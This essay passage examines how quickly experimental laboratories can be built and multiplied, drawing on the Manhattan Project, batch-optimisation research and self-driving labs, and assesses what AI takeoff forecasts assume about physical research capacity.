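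Other war programmes also had to wait. In spring 1944 the project's orders tied up the entire American metal bellows industry, and that summer it reserved about 95% of one valve maker's capacity to machine alloy steel. Oak Ridge used less electricity than people often think. Wellerstein cites electricity records that put its share of all the power generated in the United States at about 0.9%, while Gosling writes that it used a seventh.

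About 130,000 people worked on the project, roughly one American in a thousand. Many lived in crowded camps and trailers, and at Hanford so many workers quit in the first months that the Army and DuPont had to raise pay and add places to relax. K-25 replaced Wheat, a farming community of 1,000 people, according to the K-25 Virtual Museum. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died of radiation exposure from accidents in 1945 and 1946.

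Hanford is still one of the most contaminated places in the United States. Officials estimate that the remaining clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, many times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. Most of the waste comes from Cold War production, but the wartime plants were already storing radioactive waste in underground tanks and releasing some of it into the soil and air.

### How good a precedent it is

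The project shows that a rich government can build new kinds of plants very quickly. Reactor B began running 13 months after builders broke ground, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium about two years after the Army opened an office at Hanford. But K-25 took up to 21 months to start operating, about as long as the average chip factory since 1990. That was still impressive because K-25 was larger and used an untried process, but even near-unlimited priority didn't reduce construction to a few months.

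The project also had an unusually clear goal. Groves told scientists to drop any research that didn't help make a bomb, and he could judge each plant by how much usable material it produced. Someone building a thousand laboratories for biology or materials science wouldn't have such a simple test, and might not know for years which ones were worth copying.

Wellerstein suggests that the Manhattan Project was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Nearly three-quarters of the money went on building plants and other start-up costs. He thinks that Germany failed to make a bomb mainly because it never reached the industrial stage, and that gaps in its physicists' knowledge mattered much less. If he is right, the project is better evidence of how fast a country can build factories than of how fast it can make discoveries. But the two are hard to separate, because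 the engineers had to solve many scientific problems to get the plants working.

The Soviet Union's bomb also suggests that knowing what works doesn't remove the need to build it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, secretly gave the Soviet Union detailed information, including the design of the plutonium bomb. It still took the country four years to get from the start of its crash programme in August 1945 to its first test in August 1949. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and the war had devastated much of its territory, so the United States could probably have built a copy faster.

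## How much calendar time extra laboratories save

A new laboratory can easily open too late to help the research that prompted it, though Hanford's reactors started up in time to supply a bomb. The time a new laboratory saves depends on how much of that research is left when it opens and how much of the remaining work can run in parallel.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a research programme has D dependent rounds of w experiments each. The laboratories working on it can together finish c experiments a week, and one experiment has a turnaround time of t weeks. Each round lasts t or w/c weeks, whichever is longer, so the whole programme takes

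D × max(t, w/c) weeks.

D is close to what Trammell calls serial depth. In a made-up programme, a team needs 10 rounds of 1,200 experiments, and each experiment takes two weeks. One laboratory can run 200 at a time, so it finishes 100 a week.

| Laboratories | Length of each round | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | 120 weeks |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 6 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
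| 10 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 100 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |

Six laboratories can run a whole round at once, so adding more saves no time. A few spares would still be useful, because machines break down.

The table assumes that all the laboratories exist at the start. The next table assumes that the team starts with one laboratory and later opens nine copies of it.

| Nine copies open in | Programme ends in | Time saved |
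|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Week 20 | 100 weeks |
| Week 20 | Week 38 | 82 weeks |
| Week 74 | Week 82 | 38 weeks |
| Week 100 | Week 104 | 16 weeks |

If the copies are ready in week 20, the first laboratory has already finished the first round and 800 experiments of the second. The ten laboratories start the other 400 at once and finish them in week 22, and the last eight rounds take 16 weeks. If the copies are not ready until week 100, they save little, because only two-thirds of the ninth round and all of the tenth are left. The made-up schedule in the first section allowed 17 months for copying a laboratory, which corresponds to week 74.

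A programme with only five of these rounds would take one laboratory 60 weeks, so copies that take 74 weeks to build would open too late to help. But if the team ran such programmes one after another, each one started after the copies opened would take 10 weeks instead of 60. The reason to build copies is therefore often to speed up research that hasn't started yet.

### Which fields gain most

Turnaround times vary widely between fields. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024), in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, needed nine hours to make a new enzyme and measure how well it withstands heat. Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, took about a week to test each round of 96 reactions.

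A single round of experiments can take days or weeks. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) describes robots that make metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms joined by carbon-based molecules. Making a sample takes a couple of days, or several if it needs repeated washing, and measuring it takes about another day. In *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* (Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2022), turning human stem cells into retinal cells took 40–45 days per round.

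The table uses these figures and the wafer times from the section on cleanrooms. For ageing, it uses the 1,000 hours that solar panels usually spend in hot, damp air during testing. For animal studies, it uses the usual two-year cancer study in rats. It assumes ten rounds of experiments, each dependent on the one before, and a laboratory that can run a tenth of a round at a time.

| Experiment | Turnaround | Ten rounds, one laboratory | Ten rounds, ten laboratories |
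|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme assay | 9 hours | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| Chemical reactions | 1 week | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| Metal-organic crystals | 3–7 days | 10–23 months | 1–2 months |
| Cell culture | 40–45 days | 11–12 years | 13–15 months |
| Solar panel ageing | 6 weeks | 11 years | 14 months |
| Complete chip wafer | 3–6 months | 25–50 years | 2.5–5 years |
| Rat cancer study | 2 years | 200 years | 20 years |

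Ten copies of a laboratory make every programme in the table ten times as fast, so they save the most calendar time where experiments are slow. But the slowest programmes still take too long to be much use. For example, nobody would plan ten rounds of rat cancer studies, even with unlimited laboratories.

A hundred copies of a laboratory may help cell culture the most. Kanda and colleagues' robot could test 48 conditions at a time. It ran three rounds in 111 days, and the team's measure of how well the cells had developed rose by 88%. With 4,800 conditions in each round, one robot would have needed more than 30 years and a hundred robots about four months. In ageing research, another climate chamber may add enough capacity without a whole new laboratory.

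At the other extreme, *A field guide to flow chemistry for synthetic organic chemists* describes an automated system that found good conditions for making a drug in 15 experiments over 13 hours. A second such system could have saved a few hours at most.

Rounds often take much longer than the experiment itself. Rapp and colleagues' 20 rounds could have taken one to two weeks of continuous work, but took nearly six months because of robot faults, restocking and a shipping delay that stopped work for two and a half months. The rounds that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo had similar delays. Extra laboratories can't speed up a late delivery, but they can shorten queues. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that experiments in shared cloud labs often wait for instruments.

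### How far wide batches can replace rounds

A team with many laboratories could run more experiments in each round and need fewer rounds, but it would have to choose more of its experiments before seeing any results. *Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions* (2016) measures the speedup as the number of experiments needed one at a time divided by the number of batches needed for an equally good result. If a search takes either 100 experiments one at a time or 20 batches of ten, the team using batches finishes five times as fast but runs twice as many experiments.

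The largest possible batch would test every candidate at once. Rapp and colleagues had only 1,352 enzymes to choose from and tested three per run, so about 450 copies of their set-up could have tested them all in nine hours. For other searches, this would be very wasteful. Sin and colleagues had 88,000 possible combinations of ingredients and temperatures for one drug-making reaction, and found excellent ones in four rounds of 96. Testing all 88,000 at once would have taken 229 times as many reactions and saved about three weeks.

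That search also shows the value of feedback. The first round reached yields above 50%. In the second, the software tried lower temperatures and yields never rose above 12%, so it returned to higher temperatures in the third round and yields passed 95%. In simulations of other reactions, batches of 24 were usually enough to find the best conditions within five rounds, so batches of 96 could add little.

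*Sequential versus Manifold Bayesian Optimization under Realistic Experimental Time Constraints* (Slautin and Kalinin, 2026) simulates a search for new alloys. A researcher can make 15 alloys on one sample in the time it takes to make one, but has to measure them one at a time. In the simulations, choosing alloys one at a time gave better results than choosing them in batches, unless batching cut the average time per alloy to less than about 60–70% of what it was without batching.

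Suppose making a sample takes ten hours, whether it holds one alloy or 15, and measuring each alloy takes two. A batch of 15 then takes 40 hours, or 2.7 hours per alloy instead of 12, so batching is clearly better. If making the sample takes two hours and measuring each alloy takes ten, batching only reduces the average from 12 hours to 10.1, and choosing alloys one at a time is better. Copying the whole laboratory avoids this measuring delay because every copy has its own instrument. Slautin and Kalinin's batches had to lie along a line through the range of possible alloys, so a team free to choose any 15 should do better.

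Mathematicians have studied how few rounds of experiments a search can have. They often score a search by its regret, the total amount by which its experiments fall short of the best possible result. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved that running experiments in batches multiplies regret by only a constant, whatever the batch size. But Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, point out that this result requires a possibly very large set of initial experiments that the proof doesn't count.

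Li and Scarlett's own method starts with a small batch and makes the next ones larger. In each batch it tests the options it is least certain about, then drops those that are very unlikely to be the best. For T experiments in total, the size of each batch is

√(T × size of the previous batch),

counting the batch before the first as 1. The search needs at most log₂(log₂ T) + 1 batches, with the logarithm rounded up.

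The made-up programme has 12,000 experiments, so this method would need five rounds instead of ten. The first four would have 110, 1,149, 3,714 and 6,676 experiments, leaving 351 for the last. Ten laboratories would take 18 weeks, only two weeks less than before, because the largest round would fill them more than three times. With 34 laboratories, every round would take two weeks and the programme would take ten weeks. Larger batches therefore raise the number of useful laboratories from 6 to 34 and halve the shortest possible time.

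This is probably too optimistic for a real search. The proof assumes that results change smoothly with the conditions, and it leaves out constant factors, so the team might need more than 12,000 experiments to do as well.

Running many experiments at once takes careful planning. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that picking the most promising experiments one by one can fill a batch with near-copies of the same idea. If the team waits for a whole batch to finish, one slow experiment delays the next round. Software can instead choose a new experiment whenever one finishes. McDannald and colleagues call the best batch size an open problem, because starting more experiments at once produces data faster, but the data are often less useful.

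In some searches, feedback hardly matters. *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (2026) replayed eight experiments in which researchers had altered many genes to see which ones changed a cell's behaviour. In one, the best selection method found 13.0% of the most important genes and random choice found 11.7%. If the important genes are scattered almost at random, earlier results are little help in choosing what to test next, so a team with enough laboratories might as well test everything at once. In another experiment, however, feedback led the new method to 85 important genes that a simpler version never found, most of them in the second half of the search.

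### What self-driving laboratories have gained

The best overview of how much algorithms help is *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 42 studies. It uses the acceleration factor, the number of experiments an ordinary search needs to reach a given result divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6 and the range was 1.3 to 100.

The sixfold advantage of self-driving laboratories is in the number of experiments, so they don't necessarily finish six times sooner. Suppose an algorithm needs 60 experiments, run one at a time, and random choice needs 360. If each experiment takes a day, the algorithm takes 60 days, while a team that can run 360 experiments at once could choose them at random and finish in one day. The algorithm would still save materials, and a team could save some time and some materials by using it to choose batches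 of experiments to run together.

Most of the studies compared the algorithm with random choice, which is a low standard. In one comparison with people, the algorithm needed 10 experiments and the experts needed 13 or 14. In another, 50 chemists were ahead of the algorithm after five experiments but behind by the fifteenth.

The algorithm's lead over random choice is largest after about 10 to 20 experiments for each setting the researchers can vary, then shrinks. Kanda and colleagues varied seven settings, so the lead would be largest after about 70 to 140 experiments, and they tested 143 conditions. With a hundred copies of their robot, they would have gone far past the range in which the algorithm helps most.

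The published factors may also be too high, because teams have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, and only about 40% reported any direct attempt to measure performance. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that extra instruments, easier tests or uncounted human work can raise an acceleration factor, and recommends reporting parallel capacity separately.

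In *The convergent laboratory*, Huerta, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a self-driving laboratory found a record-setting catalyst in 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. The laboratory, which co-author Edward Sargent helped to build, could test 30 catalysts in two hours, so some of the twelvefold gain probably came from extra capacity rather than better choices of which catalysts to test.

### Whether better prediction makes copies unnecessary

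Some of the money for new laboratories might do more good if spent on better AI models. A model that could predict most results would reduce the number of rounds and the number of experiments in each. If it cut the made-up programme to three rounds of 400, one laboratory would finish in 12 weeks, eight weeks sooner than a hundred laboratories could finish the original programme. Adding a second laboratory would save another six weeks, but adding a third would not shorten the programme further.

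There is some evidence that prediction can do this. A protein with 50 places to change has 950 variants with one change and 442,225 with two. *TALK* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which variants to measure so that a model can predict the rest. The method can plan the whole batch in advance because it calculates how much each measurement would reduce the model's uncertainty, and that reduction doesn't depend on the result. In tests on existing data, the method generally improved the predictions. A team using it would still have to make and test the variants that the model ranked highest, so the search would need at least two rounds.

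*Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes an automated laboratory that improved a DNA-copying enzyme in three rounds. About 60% of its designs succeeded in the first round and 70% in the third. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, found that using cheap early measurements as a guide to the final result substantially shortened the time to a good solution.

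A team running a single programme should improve its predictions before ordering dozens of laboratories. This argument is weaker for the world as a whole, because if each programme needs fewer experiments, researchers can start more programmes, and many already have a backlog of ideas. Models also need data to learn from, especially in new fields, and many laboratories working in parallel can produce it quickly.

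Prediction is most valuable where turnaround is longest, because extra laboratories can't shorten the wait. In cell culture, ten rounds take at least 13 months however many robots the team has. A model that made seven of those rounds unnecessary would save at least nine months.

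## What models of AI takeoff assume about experimental capacity

Forecasts of a fast AI takeoff rarely mention laboratories. The omission is reasonable in forecasts that cover only AI research, which is done mostly on computers.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says that a shortage of computing power could slow AI progress, while slow factory construction and regulation could slow AI's effect on the economy. People who take both delays seriously expect a takeoff lasting decades.

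### Experiments that run on chips

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Its authors expect AI researchers to use computing power so much more efficiently that a shortage of chips won't stop progress from accelerating. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's underlying model in December 2025. Its nearest equivalent to a laboratory is "experiment compute", the computing power a company spends on testing ideas. The model leaves out chip research, chip production and the automation of the wider economy.

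The new model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Co-author Eli Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model left out physical automation, which he thought could speed up progress substantially within a year.

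*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also models research labour as computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Better algorithms therefore speed up further research, but ideas also get harder to find, which slows it down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that the first effect could be strong enough to overcome the second.

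80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that production of AI chips doubles roughly every year. Computing is the only kind of experimental capacity that has recently doubled at about this rate. ASML plans to make only about 30% more of its most advanced chipmaking machines each year, so chipmakers can't keep doubling production for long unless they get more from each machine or make fewer chips of other kinds.

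Forecasts of what happens after AI research speeds up depend more on the supply of laboratories. In a later essay, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. A thousand people in each job could wear cameras for four months and record about 300 years of experience. That may work for jobs people already do, but the recordings would not include the results of experiments that no laboratory has run.

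### Models with physical capital

Tom Davidson's influential earlier model, described in the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, mainly estimates the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It counts laboratories as physical capital, along with every other building and machine. In the model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if capital and technology stayed fixed.

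Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than expected. Physical capital played no part in the change.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI development and the whole economy together. Its list of main variables includes capital investment but not laboratories. 80,000 Hours uses GATE as its example of a slower takeoff, in which AI, technology and industry speed up over 5 to 20 years.

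Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which advances in one research sector help the others and economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the model. Six years is long enough to build three generations of the 21-month laboratory in the first section, so construction time alone doesn't rule this out. But the result holds only if automation advances fast enough to overcome bottlenecks, which in a laboratory include jammed racks and missing reagents.

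### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, name laboratory equipment and pilot plants as possible limits and include them in a formula:

Growth rate of technology = α × (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^−2.4

C is cognitive work, P is physical labour and capital, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The 0.7 is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. The 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the −2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

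If P can't grow, making progress ten times as fast takes an immediate 80-fold increase in cognitive work, compared with about 22-fold if physical things didn't matter. Cognitive work then has to keep growing to maintain the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold increase over ten years and expect it to grow at least ten-billion-fold once AI matches human researchers. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

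They also estimate how fast P could grow. If automated factories take two years to produce their own equivalent and spend three-quarters of their output on doing so, the number of factories doubles every two and a half years. The two-year figure is based on how long it takes to build power stations and high-tech factories today, usually one to three years.

The formula has no ceiling, so enough thinking can always make up for a missing laboratory. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, instead uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits the total gain. If AI does 40% of the work of science 90 times as fast, science as a whole speeds up by only about 65%, because the other 60% takes as long as before. Infinitely fast AI would raise the gain only to 67%. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly treats the strength of bottlenecks as one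 of three things that determine AI's effect on a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science can advance quickly even if medicine doesn't, since the average across fields matters rather than the slowest field. AI could also reuse old data, simulate some experiments and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the rest. These are good points, but one of their footnotes weakens the case. If progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, ten million times as much effort gives growth of 19.6% a year. That is only a little above the 15% they need, and the calculation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. They credit the point to Trammell.

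### Trammell's scarcer input

In July 2026 Trammell generalized this point, arguing that research depends on raw inputs, such as researchers, computers and laboratories, and on "parallelization technology", the means of dividing the work, doing it simultaneously and combining the results. Whichever is scarcer limits how fast research proceeds. If a field has ten times as many laboratories but can plan only twice as many useful experiments at once, its effective research only doubles.

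Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example of parallelization technology. A laboratory equivalent would be a method for choosing a larger batch of experiments without waiting for earlier results. What happens after AI automates research depends on how fast such methods improve.

| Parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Progress explodes, as in the standard models |
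| Faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research inputs | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Hardly anyone has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents only duplicate work. The chemistry simulations in the previous section are a small measurement of this kind, in which batches of 24 reactions were usually enough.

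AI could partly overcome the limit. Trammell points out that AI systems doing research may also get better at choosing experiments, which helps even if the number of experiments stays the same. These systems can share code and experiment records without years of training, so replacing human teams with them could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together.

The argument also applies much more to research than to production, because a second identical factory doubles the number of robots made, whereas a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first.

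### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar mainly model production. Their key variable is the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. These machines would build laboratories along with everything else.

Before robots are good enough, AI would direct human workers, watching through cameras and giving advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold gain in physical output. Better individual work would contribute a factor of two, better-run firms would contribute a factor of three, and office workers moving to manual jobs would contribute another factor of two. These multiply to 12, which they round down.

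The evidence for the first two factors is the gap between average and excellent workers and firms today. David Manheim objected that Davidson and Hadshar assume worker productivity is normally distributed, so they could greatly underestimate the gain if a few workers are many times better than average. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, replied that studies usually find a normal distribution. A bigger problem for laboratories is that the scarcest equipment comes from firms, such as ASML, that are probably well run already.

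Next, robots would build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling in two ways, assuming today's machines and plenty of cheap AI to run them.

One estimate starts from US manufacturers, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper misprints both figures as billions). If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. This ignores construction time and the cost of human workers, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to roughly offset them. They think better management by AI could then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

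The other way is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Growth that fast would require building new factories in weeks, and owners would have to recover in months the costs they now spread over perhaps ten years. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems become small at a doubling time of about two years, and that replacing human planners and engineers with cheap AI could halve the cost of a robot. This method therefore also gives a doubling time of about a year or less.

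They admit that much of this is judgement. They estimate in the main text that the first doubling takes on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, though the stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in about two. The payback method has another weakness. Even if a robot earns back its price in five months, the stock can't double in that time if the next robot takes a year to arrive.

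After the first doubling, growth speeds up as robots get cheaper. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. Suppose it takes three. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The stock grows 512-fold in just over five years. They suggest that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in six weeks. But they warn that one kind of machine whose cost falls slowly could hold back everything else. Extreme ultraviolet optics and large superconducting magnets may be such machines.

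### How many robots factories could make

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates robot production by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so car factories that were half as efficient at making robots could produce roughly a billion a year. Todd thinks car makers could reach that rate in under five years by converting their factories, as they did to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year.

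Weight is a crude guide, because a robot needs parts that a car doesn't. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that the scarcest of these parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's current output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times the 16,000 built in 2025.

They then suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they find 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible. That is at most a hundredth of Todd's billion, but they assume ordinary human managers and little help from the robots. In the wartime cases they studied, demand shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor of output by about 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. Even with government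 money and wartime urgency, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Other guesses about robot numbers differ even more. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* expects a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060. Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*, put that scenario's output at a million robots a month by mid-2028, with the robot economy initially doubling in about a year. Robots may also have to improve before mass production makes sense. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker doubts that today's humanoids can handle objects anywhere near as well as people.

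Automated laboratories mostly use robot arms, which are in better supply than humanoids. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 570,000 arms, enough to provide one for each instrument needed to fill America's vacant laboratory space. The instruments would be much harder to get.

### Amodei against Narayanan and Kapoor

Two well-known essays reach opposite conclusions without modelling laboratories. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI could compress 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. He accepts that cells and animals grow at their own speed and that some experiments have to wait for others, but he expects very capable AI to gradually find ways around many of these delays, for example by inventing better measuring methods. He gives no growth rate for laboratories.

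The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's main effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. By analogy, a laboratory could own excellent robots for years before its staff learned to organise their research around them.

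The evidence so far supports parts of both views. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes that the medicines that will be approved by 2030 are already in development, so AI will have little effect on approvals by then. That favours Narayanan and Kapoor in the short run, but Amodei's decade starts only once very powerful AI exists. On the other side, laboratories such as AMP2 at Pacific Northwest, which took 127 days from contract to commissioning, show that organisations that want automation can get it much faster than factories got electricity.

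### How fast laboratories could really double

The stock-and-flow calculation in the section on instruments gives a rough test of these growth rates. If annual deliveries start at 10% of the existing stock and grow by 15–30% a year, the stock takes five to seven years to double. For a young technology, with deliveries starting at 30% of the stock, it takes a little under three. A doubling time of six years therefore looks ordinary, and three years looks fast. Doubling within one year would need something new, because makers would have to deliver as many instruments in that year as the world already has.

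Buildings would limit growth less than instruments would. Converting an existing building takes from a few months to three years, a new laboratory takes about two to three years, and builders can work on many sites at once. Approvals matter mostly for dangerous microbes, medicines and large plants. A reader's comment at thezvi notes that *AI 2027* gets around regulation with special economic zones. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a country that waived permits would soon have most of the world's industry. Either approach could remove the wait for approvals, but engineers would still have to find the leaks in new plants.

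Experimental capacity can also grow without new instruments. Running existing laboratories day and night would roughly quadruple their working hours, which is two doublings, if they had enough supplies and either night staff or reliable robots. This is the laboratory version of Davidson and Hadshar's one-time gain. In a takeoff lasting a year, it would probably matter more than all the laboratories started in that time.

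The best reply to the pessimists is that AI could avoid the wait for scarce instruments. It could redesign a mass spectrometer around parts that many factories make, tell ordinary builders what to do at each step, and write complete permit applications. Todd guesses that superintelligent help would make industry grow 2 to 10 times as fast as it has historically. A doubling that would otherwise take six years would then take seven months to three years.

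The best reply to the optimists is that someone has to build the first copy of the new design. That means buying the parts, assembling them, testing the result against a trusted instrument and fixing what goes wrong, probably several times. The pioneer plants RAND studied averaged well below their planned output late in their first year. If a redesigned instrument needs five successive prototypes and each takes two months, the first good one arrives after ten months, however fast the AI thinks. Ten months is most of a one-year takeoff but only a twelfth of a ten-year one, so the time needed to build equipment is a much better argument against the shortest forecasts than against the longer ones.

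### Doubling every one, three or six years

The table shows how much the doubling time matters. The last two rows use MacAskill and Moorhouse's numbers and count progress in years at the normal rate, which they take to be 1.25% productivity growth a year. In the first of these rows, cognitive work grows ten-billion-fold over the decade and can partly replace laboratories, as in their formula. In the second, cognitive work can't replace laboratories, so research effort grows only as fast as the laboratories do.

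| | Every year | Every three years | Every six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capacity after one year | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Growth in capacity after ten years | 1,024 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Progress in ten years, if AI can partly replace laboratories | 330 years | 300 years | 290 years |
| Progress in ten years, if AI can't replace them | 80 years | 20 years | 13 years |

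Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, the doubling time of laboratories hardly matters, because the formula gives about 280 years of progress in ten years even if laboratories never multiply. If AI could not substitute for experiments, ten years would bring less than a century of progress even with laboratories doubling every year, and barely more than normal progress with laboratories doubling every six years. Whether their conclusion holds therefore depends much more on how far AI can substitute for new experiments than on how fast anyone can build laboratories.

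Amodei's forecast is more sensitive, because biology depends so heavily on experiments. If AI couldn't replace experiments and laboratories doubled every year, ten years would bring 80 years of progress, well within Amodei's range. If laboratories doubled every three years, each experiment would have to be worth about seven of today's to reach the lower end of that range, 50 years. If they doubled every six years, each would have to be worth about 14. Self-driving laboratories come close to the sevenfold gain, with a median sixfold saving, but that saving is mostly measured against choosing experiments at random. These figures are also for the whole economy, so they are only a rough guide to biology.

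The length of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion is proportional to the time its first doubling takes. The nine doublings in the earlier example take just over five years if the first takes one year, almost 16 if it takes three, and more than 31 if it takes six. With a first doubling of six years, Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades looks about right for physical industry, even if software moves much faster. If the first doubling takes only one year, slow adoption could still delay AI's effects, but a shortage of machines would not delay them for long.

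The software-only forecasts are the same in every column. Trammell's argument casts doubt on the fastest one, which assumes researchers could make good use of 1,024 times as many laboratories at once. In the made-up programme of ten dependent rounds, six laboratories were enough. A thousandfold increase would help mainly if AI could start hundreds of other programmes worth running.
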